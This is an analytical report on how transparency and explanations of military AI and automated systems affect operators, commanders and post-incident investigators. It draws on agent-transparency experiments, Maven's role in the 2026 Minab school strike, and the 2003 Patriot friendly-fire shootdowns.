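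Level 1 covers what the system is doing and plans to do, including its goal and progress. Level 2 covers its reasoning, including the constraints, risks and trade-offs it took into account. Level 3 covers the outcome it projects, how likely the plan is to succeed, and how uncertain the projection is.

For the reconnaissance drone, Level 1 might be "Heading east, will return to the road." Level 2 might add "Radar signal ahead is above the safe limit; battery is sufficient for a detour." Level 3 might add "Expected back on route in six minutes; remaining road likely to be photographed by noon; position of the radar uncertain." The third message gives the operator something to check, and if another unit has just reported that the radar was destroyed, the operator has good grounds to send the drone back to the road.

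All three levels are forms of display transparency, but each provides a different kind of information, and an operator does not always need all three. Chen and colleagues suggested that Levels 1 and 3 might be enough for an operator in a hurry, since an operator can sometimes judge a plan by its likely result. Bhaskara noted that nobody had tested this as of 2017.

### The first full test

Mercado and colleagues (2016) tested the three levels in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*. Participants played an operator in charge of several unmanned vehicles of different types. For each mission, software proposed its preferred plan, Plan A, and an alternative, Plan B. Participants chose between them by weighing the vehicles' speed, coverage and capabilities. They also received patrol reports, news about the vehicles and statements of the commander's intent,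 only some of which were relevant to the choice.

Every participant worked with all three displays, in blocks of eight missions each. The first display showed only the basic plan, such as a friendly boat searching one sector. The second added the reasoning, as text and as a wheel-shaped graphic whose wedges showed how much each factor counted. The third added uncertainty, using see-through wedges and vehicle icons and lines such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed".

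In each block, Plan A was right five times and wrong three times. It was wrong because of outside information, such as intelligence or the commander's intent, so a careful participant could know something the agent had not properly taken into account. The information on the display was always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong.

Adding the reasoning raised correct acceptance by 11 percentage points, to 87%, and correct rejection by 12 points, to 67%. Adding uncertainty raised correct rejection by another 14 points, to 81%, but raised correct acceptance by only 2 points, which was not a reliable difference. The table also shows what these rates imply for a block of eight missions.

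| Display | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Good outcomes in 8 | Acceptances in 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | About 76% | About 55% | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Plan and reasoning | 87% | 67% | 6.4 | 5.3 |
| Plan, reasoning and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 6.9 | 5.0 |

These results resemble the effect of the calibrating explanation in the worked example. Participants accepted about five plans in every eight whichever display they saw, but they were better at choosing which ones with the full display. Accepting every plan would have produced five good outcomes in eight. Participants did only slightly better than that when they saw the plan alone, but came close to seven with the full display.

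The improvement did not increase workload, by participants' own ratings or by objective measures, and decisions took about the same time with each display. Participants trusted the agent's recommendations more with the full display than with the plan alone. Their trust in its analysis of the information did not change, which Mercado and colleagues had expected because that information was always accurate.

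Participants never saw the uncertainty information without the reasoning, so the experiment cannot show whether a short warning about fog would have been enough. Each step changed the graphics as well as the information, so a different layout might have given a different result.

### Later experiments found a narrower benefit

Chen took part in several of the other early experiments, which supported showing the system's reasoning more consistently than showing anything beyond it. Wright, Chen and colleagues asked participants to guide a convoy through a simulated town while software suggested route changes. People who saw the reason for a suggestion, such as dense fog in the area, accepted fewer bad suggestions than people who saw only the suggestion, but this gain disappeared when the software also showed the time of the report.

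Selkowitz and colleagues measured situation awareness by pausing a simulation of a robot travelling with a squad and asking participants what the robot was doing, why, and what would happen next. Answers to the last two questions improved when the display added predicted outcomes to the robot's reasoning. When the display also showed uncertainty, scores no longer differed reliably from those with less information.

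A third group, Stowers and colleagues, used a task close to Mercado's. Participants accepted correct advice most often when they could see uncertainty, but according to Bhaskara, the study's first report, in 2016, omitted the statistics needed to judge the difference. In *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020) described a similar test in which participants defended a base with a mixed team of vehicles.

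Trust did not consistently follow performance. *Effects of Agent Transparency on Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, a 2017 report on two studies, found that more information raised trust only up to a point, and that adding information about the agent's uncertainty raised it no further. This result is acceptable, and perhaps even desirable, if the goal is calibrated reliance rather than more trust, since a person who learns that the agent is unsure has no reason to trust it more.

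The largest later body of work comes from the University of Western Australia, working with Australia's defence scientists. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), 131 students each completed 200 missions. An aid called the Recommender chose between two vehicles by comparing their travel time, fuel use and risk of discovery, taking into account conditions such as rain on the route. It was right 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it had left out a condition or miscalculated its effect.

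The simpler display showed how heavily the Recommender weighted each quality. The fuller one also had bar charts showing the Recommender's calculation for each vehicle. If the Recommender had not accounted for the rain, the rain symbol was missing from the chart, and participants could find the mistake by comparing the chart with the map. The researchers also put small, harmless errors into some of the correct recommendations, so that participants who rejected every plan containing an error would sometimes be wrong.

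With the fuller display, participants accepted 91% of the right advice, up from 86%. They rejected 73% of the wrong advice instead of 72%, which is no real difference. They also decided about a second faster, in 10.7 seconds on average, and reported slightly less workload. In 100 missions, these rates give about four more good outcomes, almost all from accepting right advice.

Sensitivity, *d′*, rose from 1.81 to 2.15, so participants became better at telling right advice from wrong. But *c* fell from −0.25 to −0.39, so they also became more willing to agree. For wrong advice, the two changes cancelled out. Participants could recognise it better but needed more convincing to reject it, so they accepted it about as often as before.

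Whether the greater readiness to agree is a fault depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. When advice is right three times as often as it is wrong, the best value of *c* is ln(*k*/3)/*d′*, where *k* is again how many times worse it is to accept wrong advice than to reject right advice. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the best value is about −0.5 for participants with the fuller display. They were still a little too reluctant to agree, so the shift was in the right direction. If accepting wrong advice is three times as bad, the best value is 0 and the shift was in the wrong direction. A display that suits the routing of supply drones could therefore be a poor choice for approving targets, even if it affected operators in both jobs in the same way.

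Other experiments with this task gave similar results. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff and colleagues, 2023) found that a fuller display raised the rate at which people accepted correct advice from 88% to 94%, but had no overall effect on how often they rejected wrong advice. People with the fuller display rejected wrong advice less often when the aid was highly reliable than when it was less reliable.

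*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025), the most recent paper, pooled six of the group's experiments. On average, the fuller display led to more correct acceptances, better sensitivity, faster decisions, lower workload and higher trust. It did not improve correct rejection, and it made people more inclined to agree with the aid. In the two new experiments, with 73 and 88 students, the fuller display did not significantly improve sensitivity overall. The pooled figures are more credible because they include these weaker results.

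Reviews that cover a wider range of tasks are somewhat more favourable. Van de Merwe and colleagues (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, include studies in which both correct acceptance and correct rejection improved. Sargent and colleagues combined 89 experiments. According to *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation*, a 2026 paper that summarises their results, they found fewer errors and improvements in speed, trust and effective reliance, but also possible overreliance when the system was wrong.

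There is good evidence that showing an aid's reasoning helps people accept right advice, but much weaker evidence that it helps them reject wrong advice. Mercado's large gain in correct rejection is the exception. This may be because the agent's mistakes came from outside information that participants had in front of them, whereas the Australian students had to check a calculation. Mercado's agent was also wrong more often, in three of eight missions, which gave people more reason to check, and its messages about uncertainty named a specific doubt, such as the effect of fog.

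### Confidence labels and explanations on request

A designer might instead show the system's confidence as a single word or number, hoping for the same benefit. In the 2024 experiment, Tatasciore and colleagues gave about half the participants such a label. The participants knew that "highly confident" advice was right 90% of the time and "somewhat confident" advice 60% of the time.

Participants used the label, but it made no difference to their overall accuracy. They rejected 74% of the wrong advice marked "somewhat confident" and only 64% of the wrong advice marked "highly confident", but they also rejected more correct advice when the label showed lower confidence. The label changed how willing people were to agree with the advice without making them better at finding the mistakes.

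Airline-style warnings can fail in a similar way. In an earlier study of pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft, McGuirl and Sarter found that continually updated confidence information made pilots less prone to follow the system blindly. But many pilots rejected all low-confidence advice, including advice that was right. With the Australian labels, rejecting all low-confidence advice would have produced 65 good outcomes in 100 missions, compared with 75 for accepting everything, because even the low-confidence advice was right more than half the time.

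A confidence figure also means little if the system is working in conditions unlike those it was trained in. If a drone was trained only in dry weather, 95% confidence in heavy snow should not reassure its operator. Cancro and colleagues therefore recommend pairing the figure with an estimate of how closely the current input resembles the training data, which lets the operator see when to disregard the figure.

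Another idea is to let operators call up the explanation when they want it, on the theory that people read more carefully what they have asked for. Tatasciore and colleagues made this the main question of their 2025 paper and found that participants chose the fuller display in only 41% of missions, although it added no waiting time and did not clutter the screen. Participants chose it more often for missions they considered difficult, but labelling a mission as high-risk did not affect their choice. Their decisions were no more accurate than with a fixed display. Overreliance happens mainly when operators do not suspect a problem, which is also when they are unlikely to request an explanation.

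### From the simulator to combat

The undergraduates in the Australian experiments had received less than an hour of instruction and some practice. They were still improving when the experiments ended, and Tatasciore and colleagues accept that experts might use the displays differently. An experienced drone crew could already know which factors the aid tends to overlook and check those first. The crew could also have learned to approve recommendations by habit.

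The finding that explanations take no extra time is among the least likely to carry over to combat. Participants had about 25 seconds for each choice and few other duties, while a crew may have to watch several aircraft, answer the radio and look for threats. Tatasciore and colleagues report from earlier work that people use automated advice less accurately under high time pressure or when they have other tasks, and that a fuller display does not appear to prevent this. The information may still help a busy operator.

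Laboratory aids are also wrong unusually often, because researchers need enough wrong advice to measure how people respond. An aid that was wrong in one case out of four would probably never reach a combat unit. When mistakes are rare, people have less reason to look for them, as Gegoff's results with the more reliable aid suggest. The Australian students also learned after every mission whether the aid had been right. A drone crew may find out days later or never, so it has far less chance to correct its mental model. Both differences suggest overreliance would be a bigger problem in the field than the laboratory.

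Rejecting advice was easy in these experiments because Plan B was right whenever Plan A was wrong. An operator who overrules a real system has to find a better option, and may make matters worse. The 100-recommendation example has the same weakness, since it counts every rejection of wrong advice as a success.

The explanations were better than many that a learned policy could provide, because researchers decided in advance when the aid would fail and the display accurately showed what the aid had taken into account. A post hoc explanation of a neural network may not reflect what the network did, so the chart could include the rain even though the network had ignored it. An enemy can also corrupt the data before it reaches the system. If the drone receives a false satellite position, its display will show sound reasoning from that position, perhaps with high confidence. The National Academies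 call for research on how to alert people that a system is near its limits when the system cannot detect this itself.

A military can reduce some of this uncertainty by repeating the measurement with its own crews and equipment, under realistic workload. Instructors would mix a small number of wrong recommendations into otherwise good advice, withhold immediate feedback, and record separately how often crews accept and reject correct recommendations and wrong ones. They should give some of the wrong recommendations convincing explanations, since crews are most likely to accept these.

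## Explanations for commanders who decide whether to use the system

A commander seldom watches a system choose individual actions. By the time a reconnaissance drone turns east over a ridge, its commander has already made the important decision, to send the drone up the road instead of a patrol. To decide well, the commander needed to know how the drone would probably perform on that road, in that weather and against that enemy.

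The commander also needs to know how the drone will interpret its orders. Suppose the order is to photograph the road by noon, which the software can turn into numbers in several ways. If it treats noon as a fixed limit, the drone may skip the last stretch of road to get back in time, whereas if it treats full coverage as fixed, the pictures may arrive at one o'clock. If training penalised the loss of the aircraft heavily, the drone may abandon the road at a faint radar signal, even when the brigade would gladly risk a cheap drone for the pictures. Armies check a human subordinate's understanding with a backbrief, in which the subordinate describes how they intend to carry out the order. Staff can run a similar check on the drone by simulating the order with different deadlines and comparing the flights.

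Finally, the commander sets limits on where, for how long and against what the system may act. In *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Schneider interviews Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the office that rewrote the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. Horowitz describes a missile that a pilot fires at an enemy radar. After a certain distance, the missile turns on a seeker, finds a radar and destroys it without human supervision. That radar might be on the roof of a school, so before launch the pilot has to choose an area where the radars are away from civilians, and a flight short enough that this will still be true when the missile arrives.

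The chair of a United Nations expert group listed similar limits in 2021. McFarland reports in *Reconciling Trust and Control* that they included limits on the weapon's surroundings, how long it operates autonomously and how far it may move. Each limit reduces the number of situations the weapon can encounter, and so the number the commander has to know about.

### Building a statement of competence

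A statement of competence sets out what a system can do, in which conditions and how reliably. It starts from test results, which the testers should sort by condition. The table shows an invented record for the drone, in which a flight counts as a success if the drone photographs the whole road on time.

| Conditions | Successful flights | Success rate that the record supports | Drone's own forecast |
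|---|---|---|---|
| Light wind, no radar | 58 of 60 | At least 90% | 96% |
| Strong headwind | 14 of 20 | At least 49% | 74% |
| Enemy radar in range | 3 of 12 | At least 7% | 30% |
| Snow | No flights | None | 95% |

The drone succeeded on 82% of all flights, but that figure does not describe its performance in any one condition. The third column gives a cautious lower limit on the true success rate. If the true rate were any lower, a record this good would occur less than 5% of the time. A short record leaves doubt even if it is perfect. After *n* flights without a failure, the highest plausible failure rate *p* is the one for which (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which is about 5% for 60 flights and 53% for four.

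The last column comes from the drone itself. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes how a system that plans with a model of the world can estimate its own competence. A person first sets a standard, such as covering the whole road by noon. The system then simulates the mission many times and compares the results with the standard. Israelsen and colleagues call this indicator outcome assessment. A second indicator, solver quality, measures how well the planning software handles this kind of problem. The other three cover whether the system's model and data are valid, whether its objective matches the user's intent, and how it has performed in the past.

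Israelsen and colleagues give detailed methods only for outcome assessment and solver quality. Yet a commander in unfamiliar terrain would most want to know whether the drone's model of the world is right and whether it has interpreted the order correctly. A simulation cannot answer these questions if it uses the same faulty model. The drone predicts 95% success in snow because its model leaves out the effects of snow on the battery and camera.

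A system can correct some of these errors during the mission. *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2023) tested a method on a simulated delivery task that compares what the system observes with what its model predicted, and reassesses the system's confidence when the two diverge. A drone using this method could lower its forecast when snow drained the battery faster than expected. But the commander would get the warning only after launch, and only for problems that make observations differ from predictions. If a classifier confidently mistakes a truck for a tank, the method may not produce a warning.

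An experimental US Air Force program for recognising targets failed in this way. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports Major General Daniel Simpson's 2021 account. The program performed well with data from a sensor that looked for a single missile at an oblique angle. With data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above, it was right about 25% of the time, but its confidence was 90%. Simpson blamed the training data. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so his account does not show which mattered most. A commander who had seen only the first results and the program's confidence would have had no warning of the failure.

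The statement of competence should therefore list the conditions that nobody has tested, and should not substitute the system's own forecast for the missing tests. Commanders can also keep the task narrow. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Cropsey, an Air Force leader, argues that people who use AI for a restricted purpose still have a fairly good idea of what the results should look like and can notice when the results are wrong.

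### Wood's case for predictability over explanation

Wood thinks explanations are valuable to designers but much less useful to commanders and crews. He points out that many autonomous weapons contain no opaque AI. An anti-radiation missile searches for the radio signature of a radar or jammer, and some anti-tank munitions detect heavy vehicles by vibration or sound. Their users can learn the targeting rules directly.

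Wood adds that opacity is sometimes harmless. In DARPA's trials of simulated air combat, AI pilots outperformed human pilots in several respects, although people probably could not explain some of the AI pilots' decisions. Wood considers targeting mistakes much less likely in a fight between jets. He may be too optimistic, since friendly fire destroyed three American F-15s over Kuwait in 2026, according to Military Times' *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury* (2026).

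Wood then argues that users need predictability more than reasons. Holland Michel gives the example of a drone that maps a network of tunnels. Nobody can list its movements in advance, because nobody knows what is in the tunnels. Wood replies that the same is true of soldiers sent on that mission. If the crew knows how the drone reacts to a blocked passage or a person with a lamp, they can use it responsibly without knowing why it reacts that way.

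Wood also argues that explanations are useless during an unsupervised mission because nobody is there to read them. He thinks explanations given before launch are little better, because they would have to cover every object the system might meet, from every angle and in every light. A full list would be too long to use, and a short one might omit the combination that causes an accident. This argument is convincing for explanations of single actions, but less so for a summary of the system's policy. A sentence such as "the drone leaves its route when it detects a radar" covers thousands of situations, and a commander can use it before launch.

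When a person does supervise the system, Wood fears that explanations will create false confidence. A crew that has seen the system perform well may start to treat its explanations as justifications and miss the flawed ones. Commanders may assume that, because two systems both provide explanations, a crew trained on one can run the other. Officials may treat explainability as a formality. Wood does not measure these risks, but the first has some support from the experiments in which fuller displays made people more inclined to agree with an aid.

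Wood believes that training people and machines closely together helps more than explanation does, and compares military AI with combat dogs. A handler can't see into a dog's mind but knows when the dog is likely to misbehave. Wood can distinguish at least six kinds of sniffing in his own dog, Buddy. He could tell a stranger that Buddy's sniffing is faster and more frantic when Buddy knows food is nearby, but the stranger would have to ask "Faster and more frantic than what?" Wood expects a handler to predict their own dog's behaviour better than an animal psychologist would, even though the psychologist may know more about what causes dogs' behaviour.

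Wood also cites the USS Vincennes, whose crew mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. He argues that the cause of the mistake was poor cooperation between people and equipment, and between units, and that the ship's combat system was not opaque in principle.

### People as handlers of AI systems

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, develops the comparison into a way of organising crews. Future handlers would join while the system was still in training. They would learn what data it was trained on, see its mistakes and how engineers corrected them, and try to trick or break it, so they could later advise commanders from experience of its failures. In the field, an officer would give the order, and the handler would judge whether the system could lawfully and safely carry it out, and halt the strike if not. Afterwards, the handler would help technicians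 find faults and have a say in any retraining.

Wood accepts that machines differ from dogs in important ways. Networked software can spread an error across many vehicles, whereas a dog's mistake is confined to that dog. AI systems fail because of programming errors, jamming or corrupted training data rather than fear or frenzy, so handlers must watch for different signs. Handlers may also grow too attached to a machine. Wood cites a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a disabled robot. Wood suggests pairing handlers with a program that can move to another vehicle, so that they remain willing to lose the vehicle.

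Nobody has yet shown that this approach improves commanders' decisions, and Wood calls his account a sketch. He also makes two concessions that weaken the comparison. Familiarity may not lead directly to good predictions, as pet owners do not always predict their animals' behaviour well, and handlers need some technical knowledge. In the Oregon State experiment, people who spent a session predicting an AI agent's moves did not seem to improve with practice, although months of joint training might produce a different result.

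The approach would also be expensive. Wood proposed in 2024 that each handler should look after one system or a small linked group, which would be hard to arrange for thousands of cheap drones. Each retraining of a system could change the behaviour its handler had learned to expect.

Wood is more open to explanations in the newer paper. He says they could help a handler who already knows the system, though they could also create a false sense of security and dull the handler's instincts. He concludes that only research on real teams, with and without explanations, can settle the matter.

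### When the conditions are new

The best reply to Wood is that past behaviour is a good guide only in familiar conditions. The sergeant who has flown the drone fifty times knows that it leaves the road near a certain ridge. The brigade then moves to a valley with higher ridges and no enemy radar. If radar caused the earlier turns, the drone should stay on the road. If the drone learned in the simulator to turn at ridges, it may turn even more often. If it turned because it was short of battery in a headwind, its route will depend on the wind in the valley.

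The commander cannot tell from the fifty flights which of these causes is the right one if the ridge, the radar and the wind were always present together. A commander who knew the cause would know which difference between the valleys matters. Wood's handler would know to be careful in a new place, but a general warning does not help a commander choose between the drone and a patrol.

Wood has a partial answer. Handlers who had tried to break the drone might already have flown it past a ridge with no radar and learned the cause by experiment. Joint training can therefore teach some of what an explanation would, though an explanation can still save time by suggesting which of many experiments to run.

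A commander who knows one cause of a system's failures may wrongly assume that it is the only one. A commander who knew that Shaya's radar-recognition networks relied on the background would have been right to distrust them on new ground. But hiding the background recovered only a small part of the accuracy they lost there, so a commander who hid it and then trusted the networks would have made a serious mistake. Knowing a reason for failure can justify cancelling a mission, but approving one in new conditions still requires tests in those conditions, even if there is time for only a few flights.

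### A thousand targets in a day

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their 2026 air campaign against Iran. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, by the White House's count, they hit more than 13,000 in 38 days. Officers used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines radar signals, imagery and intercepted communications, ranks possible targets, and suggests which unit and weapons to use.

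Maven only recommends targets for people to approve, so it is decision-support software rather than an autonomous weapon. Wood's point that nobody is there to read an explanation therefore does not apply to Maven. The dispute is about whether the people approving the targets have time to read one.

Commanders defend the speed of AI tools. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, said that the tools let leaders decide faster than the enemy can react, and that people make the final decisions on what to strike. Lieutenant General Michael Conley told senators that AI tools had cut the time to get secret threat intelligence to aircrews from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. He said the military had data indicating that this had saved many aircraft, Military Times reports. Conley was describing his own command's work, and his example concerns warnings to friendly aircraft. The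 benefit of speed in those warnings does not justify the same speed in targeting, because a false warning may cause a detour, while striking a false target can kill civilians.

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles struck an elementary school in the town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The Pentagon has not released its investigation, but officials involved in it blamed outdated intelligence, too little time to finalise targets, cuts in civilian-protection staff, and overreliance on AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

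The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. An analyst reportedly noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. Officials said that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*.

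AI's role in choosing the school remains unresolved. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site. That is compatible with the view of retired general David Petraeus, who said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026).

Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a London think tank, warned more broadly that approval could become a formality because people rely on the machine's output. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval might not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The officials' account of Minab fits this concern, but it comes from anonymous sources describing an unpublished report and does not show how often approval was a formality in the other strikes.

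Reviewers may have little time to check each target. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, so ten reviewers working around the clock could spend about 14 minutes on each. War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* reports that Project Maven has since claimed a pace of 5,000 targets in a day, which would leave the same reviewers less than three minutes per target. Planners can check targets before a war starts, but officials say that the order for an overwhelming first assault shortened this stage too.

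An explanation of Maven's recommendation might not have saved the school, because it could have accurately cited the database entry for a Revolutionary Guard facility when the entry itself was wrong. The entry's date and source would have been more useful, along with a notice that another system held conflicting information. Even a handler with long experience of Maven would not have known which of a thousand entries was out of date.

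Combining many sources can also make a picture look more certain than it is. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, recalls leading a Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all pointed to the same conclusion. He authorised his men to fire, they fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos opposes letting machines make such decisions, but thinks software that flagged contradictions might have helped him.

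A commander who cannot examine every target can still examine the rules for adding targets to the list. These include how recent the imagery must be, which disagreements between databases stop a strike, and which targets need a full human review. Software can apply such rules quickly. According to The Decoder, some targeting experts hope that automatic checks against public services such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for people to examine. After the strike, Palantir built tools to look again for intelligence that would disqualify a target.

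Automatic checks find only the problems someone thought to look for, so a commander should also have reviewers examine a random sample of targets from scratch. Suppose 10 of 1,000 targets are wrong and reviewers recognise every error they see. A sample of 100 has about a 65% chance of containing at least one wrong target, and a sample of about 260 has a 95% chance. If reviewers find an error, the commander has reason to stop and recheck the whole list. Even if they find none, there may still be wrong targets outside the sample, such as a school.

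The commander can also limit each day's strikes to the number of targets that reviewers can properly check. In the opening assault on Iran, however, officials say the administration demanded speed, so the commander may not have had sole control over the pace.

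## Explanations for those who assign responsibility afterwards

Investigators of an accident or a possible war crime have to establish what happened, why the system acted as it did, and who could have foreseen or prevented it. They can use logs to establish what happened and an explanation of the system to establish why. Who could have foreseen or prevented it is a question about people and institutions, which even a perfect explanation of the system can leave unanswered.

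In the case of the platoon that drove into an ambush on the stretch of road the drone had not photographed, the flight log shows when the drone turned east. A rerun of its software might show that it turned because of a faint radar signal, and that it would have flown on if the signal had been a third weaker. The investigator would then know why the drone turned, but not whether anyone had asked the developers for such a cautious drone, whether the testers had seen it abandon roads before, or whether the platoon leader knew that the last pictures were missing.

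| Question | Records that investigators need |
|---|---|
| What happened? | Sensor data, positions, commands, weapon releases and radio traffic, all timed by clocks that agree |
| Why did the system do it? | The exact software version and settings, the inputs as the software received them, and its scores for each available action |
| Who could have foreseen or prevented it? | Orders and limits; what each person's screen showed, when and for how long; test reports and who received them; training records; who approved the software version |

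Investigators need the software version that the drone was running during the ambush. A week later it may be running a retrained policy, and rerunning that policy would not explain what the drone did. If the policy picks actions by probability, investigators also need the random numbers it drew, because without them a rerun may produce different actions. They need a recording of the operator's screen as well, because the operator may never have seen what the computer had stored. The recording has to show when each item appeared, since a warning displayed two seconds after the order to fire cannot have influenced the order.

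### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if a person authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless a person stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes the system's history. Hawley, an Army psychologist, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and led the Army's study of its crews after the shootdowns.

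The first aircraft was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF's board of inquiry. Patriot's computer classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew saw the symbol for such a missile heading straight at them. Their equipment sent the electronic challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence.

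Patriot misclassified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile because the jet met its written rules, which specified a certain flight profile and no reply to the challenge. The rules were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado's descent matched them. The jet did not reply because its transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display. Few learned policies will ever come with an explanation this complete.

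The explanation did not settle who was responsible, and the board named eight contributory factors. The board thought the rules should have been narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq. The crew's training had focused on generic threats, not on recognising false alarms. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the airspace. The battery also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted identification check that all coalition aircraft used. The people who wrote the return procedures had not allowed for the positions of the Patriot batteries. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed, but crews had learned to engage early and trust the system.

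US Central Command's investigation reached narrower conclusions. According to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), it attributed the misidentification to the transponder, found no negligence by the crew, and led to no charges or discipline. Those conclusions are compatible with the British findings, since the crew could have followed bad rules correctly and still killed two allies.

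The second aircraft was a US Navy F/A-18, which Patriot missiles destroyed over Iraq on 2 April. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had wanted a second check before any launch, so units stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby. Hawley says electromagnetic interference then caused the system to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but the batteries under him were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the ballistic missile with its own seeker and found the F/A-18.

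Central Command's public summary gives a different account. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), two batteries and a command centre each mistook the jet for a missile, and each one's report made the others more confident. The command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles. The summary does not explain why the operators made this mistake.

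Whether anyone decided to fire matters most for responsibility, and the two accounts disagree about it. Central Command says people did, while Hawley says the director gave an order without realising that it would make a launcher fire. A recording of the order, the launch mode of each battery and the director's screen could show which account is right. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, observed that investigators of the war's friendly-fire incidents often had too little data to determine the exact causes.

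The inquiries also disagreed about punishment. According to Hawley, an Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting the missile in flight. Central Command later announced that no disciplinary action was warranted.

### What the Army could have foreseen

One could foresee that Patriot would mistake some jets for missiles without knowing why it would misread any particular one. The Defense Science Board counted nine engagements of enemy missiles amid some 41,000 coalition flights. If Patriot mistook only one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of all alarms would be false. Crews who had learned to trust every alarm would eventually shoot down friendly aircraft.

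The Army also had direct warnings. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that earlier tests had shown Patriot was prone to misclassify what it tracked. The developers did not fully fix the problem in later software, and the information did not reach the crews' training. Hawley himself had warned about the risks of automated air defence in a 1992 paper. He traces the crews' mistakes to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles and had lost some of the skills needed to keep track of everything else in the air.

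The absence of punishment is therefore weak evidence that nobody could have prevented the deaths. Some inquiries do not look for wrongdoing. After an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers in Kuwait in 2026, an official said the Army's inquiry had focused on the facts and that looking for misconduct would have required a different approach, according to WSOC-TV's *Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait evaded US defenses*.

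### The law on attacks that nobody can explain

The Patriot crews had killed allies, so the inquiries judged them by rules of engagement and military procedure. When an attack kills civilians, investigators also apply the law of armed conflict. Salmanowitz (2018), in *Explainable AI and the Legality of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, an article for the website Lawfare, sets out its three main principles:

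- Distinction: the attacker must direct the attack at combatants and military objects, and not at civilians or their property.
- Proportionality: the harm to civilians that the attacker expects must not be excessive compared with the expected military advantage.
- Precautions: the attacker must take feasible steps to spare civilians, which include checking the target.

These duties apply to people, who have to decide before they know the result. The law therefore judges a commander on the information reasonably available at the time. Lawyers often call this the Rendulic rule, after a German general who devastated northern Norway in 1944 because he thought Soviet troops were close behind him. They were not, but an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him of that charge because of how the situation had appeared to him. The U.S. Air Force's *Friendly fire investigation findings released*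 (2004) reports that American investigators similarly concluded that two pilots who fired on US Marines at Nasiriyah in 2003 had acted appropriately on the information they had.

An explanation that a commander sees before an attack later becomes evidence of what the commander knew. Suppose an armed drone labels a parked vehicle a tank, the commander approves the strike, and the vehicle turns out to be a farm truck. If the screen showed for two minutes that the label depended mostly on the trees behind the vehicle, the commander had a reason for doubt and ignored it. If the screen highlighted the hull instead, the commander has a better defence, and the investigator should then ask whether the explanation had low fidelity and whether the people who supplied it knew this.

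It is hard to judge whether a warning was "reasonably available" when it was two clicks away on a page the commander never opened. The answer depends on how much time the commander had, what the training had covered, and whether other commanders would have looked. A commander cannot escape responsibility by refusing to look, because the duty to take precautions includes feasible checks.

Written justifications need similar care. Maven, the American targeting software, uses a language model to draft a legal justification for each strike, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). Such a text can show what the software presented to the person who approved the strike, but not that the person read it or agreed with the reasons.

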